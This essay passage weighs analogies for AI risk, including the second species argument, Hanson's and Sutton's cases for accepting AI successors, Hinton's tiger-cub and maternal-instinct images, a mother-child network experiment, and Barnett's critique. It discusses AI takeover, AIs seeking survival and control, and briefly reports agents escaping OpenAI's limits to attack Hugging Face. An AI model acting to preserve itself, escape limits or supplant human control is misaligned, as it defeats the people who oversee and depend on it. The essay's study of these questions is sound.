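*The unfinished fable of the sparrows* (Bostrom, 2014) describes a weaker party that seeks out a stronger one, whereas the gorillas' ancestors did not choose to produce humans. A flock of sparrows, tired from building nests, decides that an owl could help with the work, look after the old and the young, and watch for the cat. Pastus, the elder, proposes sending scouts to find an owlet or an egg, or perhaps a crow chick or a baby weasel. A one-eyed sparrow called Scronkfinkle thinks they should first work out how to tame an owl. Pastus replies that finding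 an egg will be difficult enough, and that they can work on taming the owl after they have raised it. The flock flies off to search. The two or three sparrows who stay behind find that taming is very hard to work out, especially without an owl to practise on. The fable ends there, before any sparrow is harmed. It opens Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which he dedicated to Scronkfinkle and his followers.

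The fable describes a real timing problem. If the sparrows wait until they know how to tame an owl, they may wait forever, but if they get the owl first, they may learn too late. AI developers are somewhat better off than the sparrows because they already have fairly capable systems to practise on. But an owlet may be gentle only because it is small, and success with today's systems is likewise limited evidence about more capable ones.

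Readers of Bostrom's fable about sparrows who plan to raise an owl know from the start that owls eat small birds, so they can predict that the owl will want to eat the sparrows. Nobody has comparable knowledge of what a superintelligence would want or whether it would need humans.

Some arguments compare humanity to ants, which people kill without preying on them. In a 2015 Reddit question-and-answer session, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, Stephen Hawking said that the real risk with AI was competence, not malice. Someone in charge of a green hydroelectric project probably doesn't hate ants, he said, but if there is an anthill in the area to be flooded, "too bad for the ants". The writer Sam Harris made the same comparison in a TED talk the following year. In a passage quoted by Davey (2016), he said that people don't hate ants but annihilate them without a qualm when the ants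 seriously get in the way. He thinks machines, conscious or not, could treat people with similar disregard.

The analogy improves on Harari's mercenaries, who had to decide to betray their employer. The engineer only has to want the valley for something else and not care enough about the ants to move the dam. Still, not caring is an assumption about goals, just as greed is, and people do sometimes care about very small animals. In 1978 the US Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam in Tennessee to protect the snail darter, a fish about as long as a finger. Congress then exempted the dam from the law, and the valley was flooded. Biologists had moved some of the fish to other rivers, where they did so well that the government removed the species from its list of threatened animals in 2022. At every stage the fish's survival depended on what some group of humans happened to value.

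*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) suggests that indifference may grow with the gap in intelligence. Its example is that people keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, not because they want to enslave the species. The pigs differ from the ants because people breed pigs in enormous numbers to use them, whereas the engineer would be happy if the ants were somewhere else. Indifference also does not depend only on the size of the gap. Chimpanzees are much closer to red colobus monkeys in intelligence than humans are, yet chimpanzees hunt and eat the monkeys, sometimes alive, and only humans have set up reserves to protect them.

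Humans are the stronger party in the comparisons with gorillas, pigs and ants, as they were in the stories about hired soldiers. The comparison with aliens makes the stronger party non-human, but it is hypothetical. Hawking, Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek used it in The Independent in 2014. If a superior alien civilisation sent a message that it would arrive in a few decades, they wrote, people would probably not just reply "OK, call us when you get here" and leave the lights on. Ngo cites a similar example of Russell's to separate two easily confused issues. People might doubt that the message was genuine or that the aliens were hostile, and still agree that the world should put a lot of effort into making the arrival go well.

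Used this way, the alien analogy supports preparation without any prediction of what the aliens would do, which is about as much as Bartha thinks an analogy can support. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, now uses the comparison with more urgency. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, quotes him as telling the *Guardian* in October that people have only a couple of years to adapt to the alien beings they are creating. That deadline comes from his view of how fast AI is improving, since the analogy itself gives no timescale.

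AI systems are also less foreign than aliens would be, since they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. In a 2024 commentary in the Taipei Times, the economist Edoardo Campanella expects AI to start resembling an extraterrestrial arrival when it departs from these human examples and uses our language to build its own culture.

### An octopus and a grizzly bear

Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, calls the second species argument the most succinct argument for AI risk. As he states it, the premise is that AIs would be like a second advanced species on earth, more powerful than humans, and the conclusion is that this is scary. He says the argument is "very far from airtight logic" but likes it as an intuition pump, a thought experiment that prompts a reaction people can then examine. When he has only two sentences to explain the risk, he often says something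 like "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans". He also compares AIs to aliens, but notes that humans get to build these aliens.

Carlsmith regrets that the argument presents a new kind of mind mainly as a competitor. He describes two documentary films about people who approached an unfamiliar animal differently. In *My Octopus Teacher*, the filmmaker Craig Foster dives every day in a kelp forest off South Africa and visits the same octopus. She is wary at first, then touches his hand with one arm, and later rides on his hand and sits on his chest. Foster, who has little to fear from her, never assumes that she is like a person and patiently learns what she is like.

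Timothy Treadwell, the subject of Werner Herzog's documentary *Grizzly Man*, spent thirteen summers among bears in Alaska, petting them and telling the camera that he would die for them. He refused to carry bear spray or put an electric fence around his camp. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend. One of the men who cleaned up the site thought Treadwell had acted as if the bears were people in bear costumes. Herzog saw only "the overwhelming indifference of nature" in the bears' faces, and no kinship or mercy.

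Carlsmith thinks Treadwell was right to see the bears as fellow creatures and wrong to expect them to return the feeling. He expects AI systems to imitate humans, because developers train them to and because a system might have its own reasons to seem more human than it is. But he doesn't think the blank stare Herzog saw in the bears describes AI either. A superintelligence would understand people better than their friends do and could have perfect manners, so it would give none of the warning signs that a bear gives.

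The two films are very weak evidence about AI because each describes a single case. Foster befriended an octopus, and Treadwell lived beside bears safely for twelve summers and died in the thirteenth. The films are more useful for distinguishing sympathy from trust. Foster could safely feel both because the octopus was weak, whereas anyone who knew about grizzlies could have told Treadwell to put up a fence, however much he sympathized with the bears. People who deal with the first superintelligence will have nobody with comparable experience to ask.

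### Does intelligence explain human dominance?

The second species argument depends on its first step, so critics have looked for other explanations of human dominance. AI Impacts lists the objection that intelligence does not seem to bring dominance in species other than humans. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths or beetles, but it isn't clear that they have dominated either in any sense.

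A defender can reply that elephants have no use for controlling moths and no way of doing it. Intelligence may bring control over other species only above some threshold, where a species can invent technology and build on it. Campanella attributes roughly this view to Russell, that at some point humans crossed a threshold beyond which no other primate could compete with them. The reply is plausible, but it weakens the evidence, because the argument now rests on a single event instead of a general rule that more intelligent species dominate. Humans, unlike the gorillas, are also already above the threshold, with language, science and armies. To dominate humans in the same way, a successor would have to cross a second threshold or have an advantage so large that it didn't need to.

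The Neanderthals' encounter with modern humans is the closest there is to a test of this analogy. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours, made tools and used fire, and they disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread into their territory. This supports the idea that a second intelligent species is dangerous to the first, but gives less support to the idea that intelligence is the reason, because researchers still disagree about whether modern humans were more intelligent, more numerous or better connected. The two groups also interbred, and most people outside Africa have inherited around 2 per cent of their DNA from Neanderthals.

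Another objection is that "cognitive abilities" is too broad a term, since a calculator is better at arithmetic than any person but does not dominate people. Russell includes the calculator among arguments that hardly merit refutation, and he has a good answer to the related claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than humans, even for sequences of digits, but humans still have control over them. One group can therefore lose control to another even if it remains better at some tasks.

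However, his example can support either side. If the chimpanzees' advantage in memory did not help them, an AI's advantage in some other ability might not help it either. Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, makes this complaint about podcast guests who ask listeners to imagine being the animal. He writes that the gorilla illustrates helplessness but does not establish which capacities would make people helpless. Anyone who uses the analogy should explain what the machine can do and how that would give it power over people who may oppose it. Brock is right, though this demand matters most for systems that are ahead of people in some abilities and behind in others, since a superintelligence in the full sense would be ahead in nearly everything.

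The most serious objection is that humans may dominate through culture and cooperation more than through individual intelligence. People with bodies and brains much like ours have existed for about 300,000 years, but gorillas have depended on human decisions for only the last century or two. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved in the Australian interior in 1861, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers ate nardoo, a local fern, but did not know how to prepare it safely. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. Burke and Wills were presumably no less intelligent than the Yandruwandha, but they lacked the knowledge the Yandruwandha had learned from earlier generations.

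The same is true of animals that could easily kill a person. The Free Press' *You Are No Longer the Smartest Type of Thing on Earth* begins with a man whose pet rabbit accidentally bit his finger, and who reflects that a tiger would have killed him. One unarmed person would lose to a tiger, but zoos all over the world have tigers because the people who put them there had rifles, nets and colleagues.

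If this objection is right, AI has to be compared with human civilisation, a far stronger opponent than one clever person. But AI might still have the advantages of culture. Carlsmith's earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), takes up this point and calls the argument from human dominance suggestive but far from airtight. Non-human agents can also form groups and use and invent technology. Developers can copy and edit an AI much more easily than a brain, and information passes more easily between AI systems than between people. A supercomputer can fill a warehouse, which is far more room than a brain has inside a skull. Training also gives AI systems much of the culture that humans took 300,000 years to accumulate.

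By late 2026 there was some direct evidence that AI systems can coordinate without permission. Hinton told the *Guardian* that a few years earlier people had dismissed the idea of rogue AI agents learning to talk to each other as science fiction, and that "it's all happened". According to Constantin, the newspaper presented Hinton's remarks alongside an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents that had escaped OpenAI's limits. Such agents are far from a civilisation, but they make it harder to argue that cooperation is a special human advantage.

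Even with their culture, humans have only limited control over other species. In 1932 Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to drive some 20,000 emus off farmland in Western Australia, although local hunters, offered a bounty, killed more than 50,000 in six months of 1934. AI Impacts adds that powerful countries do not usually wipe out weaker ones, and that most colonised countries have eventually gained independence. These cases are evidence against the claim that a large difference in ability leads to extinction, but weaker evidence against Russell's claim, since a people can survive for generations without any say in its own future.

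### Gorillas did not design humans

Carlsmith considers another difference more important. Chimpanzees did nothing intentionally to steer the evolutionary process that produced humans, but people are building AI deliberately and can try to choose its goals. Bostrom made a similar point in *Superintelligence* (2014). Humanity's fate might come to depend on a superintelligence as the fate of gorillas depends on people, but, in the words of the book's summary, "we get to make the first move".

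Campanella uses the same fact as a warning, writing that the gorillas' ancestors produced their successors by pure chance, whereas humans risk doing so by design. Both uses are fair, because developers can decide to build something without being able to decide what it will want. They have plainly managed to decide to build AI, but Ngo's third premise is that they will by default fail to decide what it wants, since human desires are complex and the existing tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate.

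Dogs are perhaps the best example of one species shaping another. Over thousands of years, people turned wolves into animals that mostly like them and obey them, as the sparrows hoped to do with an owl. But people were the more intelligent species, and they could get rid of any animal that bit. There is no example in nature of a less intelligent species shaping the goals of a more intelligent one, although the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer has imagined ants trying to align humans. Because people design AI, the strongest reason to expect them to share the gorillas' fate doesn't apply, but this doesn't show how likely the designers are to succeed.

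## Children, descendants and fellow members of society

People who deliberately make a new kind of mind may regard it as a child rather than a rival. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, took this view in *Mind Children* (1988), where he predicted that robots as intelligent as humans would be common within fifty years. He wrote that machines still needed the constant attention of a newborn but would grow into something beyond anything people know, and that people could be proud when such machines called themselves our descendants. He expected humans to live off the machines' work for a time. Then the machines would leave to seek their fortunes, as grown children do, and humanity would fade away like an aged parent. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *Scientific American* in 1994 that robots would inherit the earth, but that they would be our children.

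Moravec expected much the same outcome as people who fear AI, a world that humans no longer run and perhaps no longer live in. He minded it less because he saw AI systems as humanity's children, and most parents hope their children will outlive them. The comparison works only if AI systems resemble children in whatever makes parents feel this way.

### Hanson's argument from descent

Robin Hanson, an economist who worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, turned the idea into an argument. Most of it is in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* and the rest in a post on his blog, *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*. It goes roughly like this:

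1. Natural selection favours creatures that favour their descendants, even descendants who differ greatly from them.
2. What people pass on is mostly culture. Hanson uses "genes" for whatever in a person shapes the behaviour of later generations, and thinks that for at least ten thousand years most human genes in this sense have been cultural.
3. Developers are giving AI systems these cultural genes, such as friendship, music, law and democracy, because they want AIs that can share a world with people. AIs that help to build better AIs will tend to pass them on.
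4. AIs are therefore our descendants and not a competing tribe.
5. Human descendants would also end up with strange values. They too might deceive their elders, push them out of positions of power, or even rise up and rob them.
6. So people who fear AI descendants much more than human ones are being partial to their own side.

Hanson calls this partiality "othering" and thinks it explains more of the disagreement about AI risk than any other factor. People who are partial to their own race or nation tend to think badly of outsiders' motives and to see them as all alike. In his experience, people who worry about AI likewise expect AIs to be selfish, deceptive and good at conspiring with each other, and think an AI's experiences would matter less than a human's. He finds it hard to explain why the same people hold all these views unless partiality causes them.

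Hanson compares AI to emigration into space. Someone might argue that Earth dominates for now but space is much bigger, so no one should ever be allowed to leave, in case their descendants come back and kill everyone. Hanson thinks this is a mistake, because there are no space people yet for Earth to be in conflict with. But his example is reassuring mainly because the settlers would be human, and we know roughly how humans behave. If doctors had good reason to think the journey destroyed people's ability to care about others, it would be sensible to delay the first ship, even though no space people existed yet.

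The first step of the argument is the easiest to reject, because what natural selection favours is a different matter from what people have reason to want. In some desert spiders of the genus *Stegodyphus*, the young eat their mother alive, and natural selection favours this because the young carry her genes. A person can understand this and still prefer not to be eaten.

Steps 2 and 3 are better, because nothing in the stories about mercenaries or gorillas corresponds to training on human culture. However, an anthropologist can learn all of a society's marriage customs without feeling bound by them. An AI that writes well about friendship has certainly inherited knowledge of friendship, but Hanson's argument also requires it to have inherited an attachment to friendship.

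### What Carlsmith thinks the dispute is about

Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, agrees with Hanson that worry about AI is worry about an uncontrolled "other". He thinks people should be wary of that worry, but that some "others" deserve it. If a man who likes murdering people is about to become powerful, parents are right to fear for their babies. Whether fearing AIs more than future humans is mere partiality depends on whether AIs are more likely to kill people, overthrow governments or take what isn't theirs, and on whether they are more likely to have values that would leave the future almost worthless.

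Hanson answers the first by saying that developers will design AIs to think and act roughly like humans, and that laws will restrain AIs as they restrain people. Carlsmith thinks this needs more argument. An AI could fit into the human economy without having human values, and laws against killing people might stop working if AIs controlled most of the force.

In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, Hanson points out that working adults could kill all the retirees and take their property, but don't. He credits the law and the would-be robbers' fear of becoming the next victims more than kindness. This is a good observation, but most retirees are also somebody's parents, and workers expect to be old themselves one day, whereas an AI will never become a human pensioner.

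On the second comparison, Hanson argues that human values have changed enormously and will go on changing, mostly through competition and accident rather than because people reasoned their way to better ones. Carlsmith considers this the more interesting half of the case. If Hanson is right, and our distant descendants would become like "paperclippers" (imaginary agents that want only to fill the universe with paperclips) even without AI, then anyone who cares about the future would have a reason to steer human values too, and hardly a reason to worry less about AI.

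Hanson replies that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values in advance. Carlsmith thinks our gladness is the wrong test, because nearly everyone is glad to have the values they have, and even creatures devoted to causing suffering would be. He would instead ask whether the Greeks would be glad if they understood everything. If someone could have convinced Aristotle that slavery was wrong, then Aristotle had reason to leave the future open. But Hanson denies that reason played much part in changing our values. This suggests that the Greeks would be horrified even on reflection, and that we should expect to be horrified by future values too.

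Hanson complains that people worried about AI want AIs "thoroughly brainwashed to love us". Carlsmith answers that choosing which of two possible minds will exist does not brainwash either of them. His argument is convincing within its scope, but he concedes in a footnote that current training doesn't create a mind from scratch in this way, so the complaint is more serious for real AI systems than for imaginary ones. He also admits that he still feels uneasy about controlling what later generations value.

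*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) provides some evidence about Hanson's diagnosis. The study used language models to extract the premises behind opinions about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. On that topic, optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about cause and effect and about what will happen. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about such things as how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

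This counts a little against Hanson, but Koçak and colleagues studied only the reasons people gave and made no claim about their motives. The speakers also left their value judgements unstated more often than any other kind of premise, so partiality could still be shaping the forecasts. A biased person can still be right, though, and a forecast about AI has to be checked the same way whoever makes it.

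### Welcoming the successor

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, goes further than Hanson. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, he urged people to prepare for AI to succeed humanity and not to resist it. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that no authority speaks for humanity as a whole or could make it act as one, that researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concludes that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable. He adds that people can choose whether to see the successors as offspring and take pride in them, or as strangers and be horrified.

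These premises are close to those of the second species argument, but Sutton mostly draws a more cheerful conclusion, which does not follow from them. Even if succession is inevitable, it may not be welcome, just as people seek medical care although death is inevitable. Whether humanity can be proud of its successors depends on what they do and why, not on what they are called. The philosopher Derek Shiller is more careful about this in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He argues that humanity should bring about its own extinction and leave the planet to artificial creatures with better lives, but he assumes that people will be able to give those creatures whatever traits they choose. Without that assumption, his argument does not support handing the planet to whatever a company happens to have trained.

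People who welcome succession also tend to forget that humanity, the parent in this comparison, already has children. Human parents make way because they grow old and die, and they usually leave what they have to someone they love. If AIs displaced humanity, today's children would lose their place along with everyone else. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton answered "Yes, because I have children" when the *Telegraph* asked whether he feared the future of AI.

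### Born into society

Matthew Barnett's expectations partly resemble Hanson's, but he describes AIs as fellow members of society and doesn't mention ancestry. He expects people to shape AIs deliberately to fill "largely human-shaped holes in our world". AIs would learn from human data, speak human languages and share many human concepts. They would be everywhere, working with people and befriending hundreds of millions of them. People would inspect them, test them and select the ones they trusted. Progress would probably be gradual, and oversight would increase as AI's effects grew. Barnett says this picture is deliberately evocative and not an argument, and he offers it to show why the usual comparisons with aliens and animals frustrate him. He adds that plenty could still go wrong.

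The picture describes how AI enters people's lives more accurately than a spaceship or a longship does. Barnett based it on trends in 2024 and meant it for the period in which AIs match human intelligence and begin to exceed it slightly. We may learn little from it about a superintelligence, whose work people might no longer be able to inspect.

Familiarity isn't much protection by itself, either. The village lawyer also spoke the farmers' language and did useful work for them every day, but they couldn't check the deeds. Most of the reassurance in Barnett's picture therefore comes from inspecting and selecting systems, and how well that works depends on the testing methods. Customers choose systems they like, which will often be good but may sometimes just be flattering.

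### The tiger cub

Hinton has used one image of the relationship to explain the danger and another to suggest a way out. He explains the danger in CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* by comparing humanity to the owner of a very cute tiger cub, who should worry unless "very sure" it won't want to kill them when it grows up.

The tiger cub analogy puts the burden of proof on the owner, which seems right when a mistake would be fatal, but it doesn't predict that AI will attack. It also shows that early behaviour can be a poor guide to later behaviour. The entertainer Roy Horn had known his white tiger Mantacore since it was a cub and had performed with it for years. In October 2003, the tiger seized him by the neck during a show in Las Vegas. Horn survived with severe injuries and always maintained that the tiger had been trying to help him,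 so even the person with the most experience of this animal could not settle what it had wanted.

But a tiger inherits its instincts and keeps them however kindly people raise it. An AI has no such fixed nature, so its developers can try to give it the goals they intend, although they may fail.

### The mother and the baby

Hinton has argued since August 2025 for building what he calls maternal instincts into AI, a proposal he made at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas (Fortune, 2025). He expects intelligent agents to quickly acquire two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, a version of instrumental convergence. He thinks such agents will be too clever for people to dominate, so the remaining hope is that they will want people to do well. He says the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.

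At a conference in Toronto in 2026, Hinton added that only caring AIs could protect people from rogue ones, and called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far". BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother* quotes a slide that describes caring AIs as wanting humans to realise "their full but rather limited potential".

His most recent full statement came on 20 October 2026 at Starmus, a science festival in Tenerife. According to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), he returned to the tiger cub analogy, said that getting rid of the cub was not an option because AI offers too many benefits, and proposed the analogy of a mother and baby instead. He also explained why an AI that could rewrite its own code might not remove its care for people. A mother may wish she could sleep when her baby cries, but she would not want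 to lose the instinct that gets her up, because she knows the baby would suffer.

Hinton's explanation of how an AI's care for humans might last is sound, because an agent that cares about something has a reason not to stop caring about it. But the same reasoning applies to any other goal, so an AI that cared about something slightly different from human welfare would have just as much reason to keep that goal. Developers would still have to make the AI care about the right thing first, and IBTimes UK notes that nobody has demonstrated a reliable way to do this.

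Some critics object to the word "maternal". Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, points out that many women feel no immediate bond with their baby and that mothers often learn attachment over time. She doubts that there is a ready-made instinct to copy. This is a fair criticism of Hinton's choice of words, but his proposal needs only some disposition, innate or learned, that makes a stronger party reliably put a weaker one first. Fathers and adoptive parents often have one without having given birth. If people learn part of it by looking after a child, that might be encouraging for anyone who hopes to train an AI to have it.

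The more serious complaint, made by TechCentral.ie (2026), is that people reach for biological images because they have no satisfying engineering answer. The article, which also quotes Hinton's remark that "you can't fire your mother", cites the philosopher Paul Thagard, who stresses that human maternal care depends on chemistry and physiology, which an AI lacks. Whether something else could produce similar care in an AI is an open question.

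Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who created the ImageNet database, rejected the proposal for another reason. In a CNN report carried by ABC 17 News, she called it "the wrong way to frame it" and asked for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. A year later, she shared a stage with Hinton at the same conference and described AI as a rapidly evolving tool, according to Buntz (2026) in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*. Two months before that, Hinton had said in Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI* that there can be non-biological "other beings like us". People who think of AI as a tool will naturally find it odd to give it the role of a mother.

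Li's point about agency holds even if Hinton is right about what AI is. A baby's crying can get its mother out of bed, but she decides where they live, what it eats and which doctor it sees, so the baby influences her more than it controls her. Humans in the baby's position would be better off than gorillas because they would be loved, but they would have little more say over their future. They would also stay babies, whereas real babies grow up and good parents help them do so.

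### Bringing up a network

When asked in November 2025 whether work on the proposal had begun, Hinton answered "Not really". A year later, Balogh (2026) attempted it with different roles in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*. A "mother" network raises a "child" network to look after people, because, Balogh argues, a machine has to learn care before it can give it.

The experiment takes place in a tiny simulated world where people become thirsty and ask for water, which the child must bring within two steps. If the water is poisoned, the child must replace it first. The child can also earn a reward by doing a task of its own. During the upbringing, the mother blocks harmful actions, and the child learns to reproduce her judgements as a score between 0 and 1 for every action. After she leaves, the child may choose only actions that score at least one half, and it picks among them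 according to its own reward. If no action scores that high, it takes the one with the highest score. The score works as a veto and is not added to the reward, so no task reward, however large, can make it worthwhile to let someone go thirsty.

In a second small world, where the child had to choose its words, the protected networks completed all 270 speech episodes without a harmful word, and they caused no avoidable harm across 486 episodes. Balogh also proves that a learner whose objective and inputs don't depend on what happens to the other person will learn the same behaviour whichever outcomes count as harm, so care has to come from outside such a learner's objective.

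These results depend on conditions that are easy to meet in a world with 27 possible roles but hard to meet elsewhere. Balogh defined harm in advance, fixed how the child perceives each situation, and protected the veto from the child's own learning. The experiments did not test a child more capable than its mother. Balogh also has no general result on whether the child would choose to keep the mechanism, as Hinton expects a caring superintelligence to do.

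### What parenthood assumes

Hinton sometimes makes humans the parents. Discussing the data that companies use to train AI, he asked whether you would teach your child to read with the diaries of serial killers, according to El HuffPost's *El Nobel que dejó Google avisa*. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik suggests that alignment researchers should learn from parents, grandparents and preschool teachers. *Theories of Parenting and their Application to Artificial Intelligence* (2019) proposes parenting as a frame for AI research, but adds that the institutions doing the research, which have goals such as selling advertisements or winning military contracts, might have to change radically first. Unlike parents, who are supposed to bring up a child for the child's sake, a company trains an AI to do a job.

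Whether humans or AI are the parent, the comparison depends a good deal on how human families came about. Parents care for their young because, over millions of years, lineages in which they didn't left fewer survivors. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) traces human morality to the bond between mothers and offspring, which gradually extended to mates, kin and larger groups. The case Hinton draws on is therefore much better attested than Harari's, with billions of examples that mostly turned out well, but the process that produced those results has never operated on AI.

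Even evolved care is less dependable than the analogy suggests. Jean-Jacques Rousseau sent all five of his children to a foundling hospital. Parental care can also be misdirected. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick several times its own size, partly because the chick's call sounds like a whole nest of hungry warblers. An AI that had learned to respond to signs of human happiness might similarly end up pursuing those signs instead of happiness itself.

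Shared biology also matters in the other direction, because it helps parents understand their children. Parents were once children and can recognize a tantrum, but they have no similar experience to help them understand a language model. Even without shared experience, people sometimes care for other species. Karen McComb and colleagues found in 2009 that cats asking for food add to their purr a cry with a pitch similar to a human baby's, which people hear as urgent. A weaker animal can therefore influence a stronger one of another species through an instinct that evolved for something else. That influence is limited, since owners who respond to the cry by feeding their cat also have it neutered.

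Finally, children gain power slowly, so parents have nearly two decades to notice that something is wrong, and a child who grows up cruel lives among millions of other adults who are about as strong and clever. Some royal heirs, by contrast, had their own provinces and armies. In Mughal India, Jahangir rebelled against his father Akbar, Shah Jahan rebelled against Jahangir, and Aurangzeb locked Shah Jahan in the fort at Agra in 1658 and kept him there until he died. Not every dynasty behaved like this, but these sons had the shared genes, culture and upbringing that the comparison with children relies on. A superintelligence would have only the culture, and it might become far more powerful than everyone around it in much less time than a prince takes to grow up.

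## The view that analogies should not serve as arguments

The comparisons with soldiers, gorillas and mothers have led people to opposite conclusions about AI, and some writers would rather argue without any of them. Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, argued for this in January 2024 in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*. He complains that people mistake analogies for arguments, and that speakers often intend them as arguments. In his view, analogies establish "almost nothing of importance about the behavior and workings of real AIs", yet listeners feel they have a model of how AI will behave.

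Barnett thinks this can happen even when the speaker is making a small point. Someone who compares AI to aliens may just mean that its behaviour will be hard to predict. But the word makes him think of beings who share no history or concepts with people, and of film monsters determined to exterminate humanity. Future AI may or may not have these properties, and the speaker hasn't argued that it will have any of them.

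People readily fill in such details. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recall a classic experiment in which people watched a film of moving triangles and circles and described a scene of pursuit, conflict and escape. Freire and colleagues think that once someone presents a language model as a companion or an agent, users apply many expectations from human social life to it.

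Barnett accepts analogies that explain an unfamiliar concept or convey how the speaker sees things, as long as nobody treats them as evidence. An analogy that serves as an example from a reference class could in principle be evidence, but Barnett considers it weak until somebody has searched for all the relevant cases, including those that suggest an unwelcome picture, and worked out how often each outcome occurred.

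An analogy meant to illustrate a point can easily turn into an argument for it. *analogy bank for ai safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of arguing that AI, like cigarettes, might do more harm than good, so governments should regulate it as they regulate cigarettes. This argument works only if the reasons for regulating cigarettes also apply to AI. Governments restrict cigarettes because they are addictive and kill many of the people who smoke them. Addictiveness might be a good reason to restrict a chatbot that people can't stop talking to, but regulating AI to prevent a takeover requires a different reason.

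### Chimpanzee or golden retriever

Barnett's main evidence that people misuse analogies is how they choose them. On a podcast with Rob Wiblin, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra compared training an AI to raising a chimpanzee. As Wiblin put it, the chimp may seem to be learning that people are trustworthy, but it has a different kind of mind and may be drawing other conclusions. Barnett asks why Cotra chose a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would have been equally valid. He suspects that one would have undermined her thesis.

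The chimpanzee, like Hinton's tiger cub, illustrates that an animal can be gentle with the people who feed it and still be dangerous later. Barnett accepts the chimpanzee analogy as a way of showing that misalignment is possible. But the golden retriever shows equally well that friendliness can last. He adds that training selects AIs for good behaviour, which makes it more like breeding dogs than taking an animal from the wild.

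A defender of the chimpanzee analogy can reply that dogs are the unusual case. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), Jared Diamond counted 148 species of large wild plant-eating mammals, of which people had domesticated only 14. However, those few species gave farmers across most of Europe and Asia their cattle, sheep, goats, pigs and horses, so societies that wanted tame animals often got them even though domestication failed with most species. AI developers are in some ways like a society that can try one species after another, because they can discard a model that turns out badly and train a new one. They can do this only if they notice the problem in time, and the chimpanzee analogy is a reason to worry that they might not.

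Barnett makes a similar complaint about the analogy to evolution. People who think training may give an AI unintended goals often point out that natural selection favoured humans who had children, and that humans then invented contraception. He asks why they don't compare training to learning within one lifetime, since many children grow up with roughly the values their parents taught them. Optimists also choose analogies selectively. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that AI is easy to control partly by comparing training to raising children, but parents don't usually raise children far more intelligent than themselves. Someone has to look at how training works to find out which comparison is closer.

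### What Barnett's critics replied

David Manheim, who works on catastrophic risks, replied to Barnett that there is no real alternative to analogies, because nobody has a theory of how future AI systems will think and nobody can observe systems that don't exist yet. Barnett describes his own expectations as a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. Manheim calls this "reasoning by analogy with extra steps" and points out that Barnett doesn't say why those trends should continue in a straight line.

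Manheim is right that every forecast relies on some comparison, if only between the future and the recent past. But some comparisons need fewer assumptions than others. Someone who expects next year's AI to behave like this year's can point to a common cause, because companies will probably train it in a similar way. No such cause connects AI with chimpanzees. This advantage shrinks as the forecast reaches further ahead. For a superintelligence, the chatbots of 2024 are a source case like any other, and they differ from it in an important way, since people could still check much of the chatbots' work. They may even be especially misleading, because someone who has used a chatbot every day for a year may feel quite sure what AI will do, while few people feel sure what aliens would do.

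Critics also objected to Barnett's description of AIs as born into human society and befriending hundreds of millions of people. He never mentions children, but the description sounds like one of children, and the critics thought this was mostly why it was reassuring. If it had started with incomprehensible minds that learned about people from the internet, it would be alarming to hear that they were numerous and everywhere. Barnett answered that he had meant the passage to evoke a picture, not to argue for anything, and he added a paragraph to the essay saying so. But the criticism does show an advantage of stating analogies openly. A reader who hears that AI is like a child can immediately ask whether it will grow up slowly or care about its parents, but may not think to ask this after reading only the phrase "born into our society".

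Chris Leong defends analogies on practical grounds. He thinks few people are good at abstract reasoning and most need something concrete, so anyone who gave up analogies would lose the public debate to people who kept them. He suggests guarding against bias by pairing each analogy with a plausible alternative and explaining which is closer to AI.

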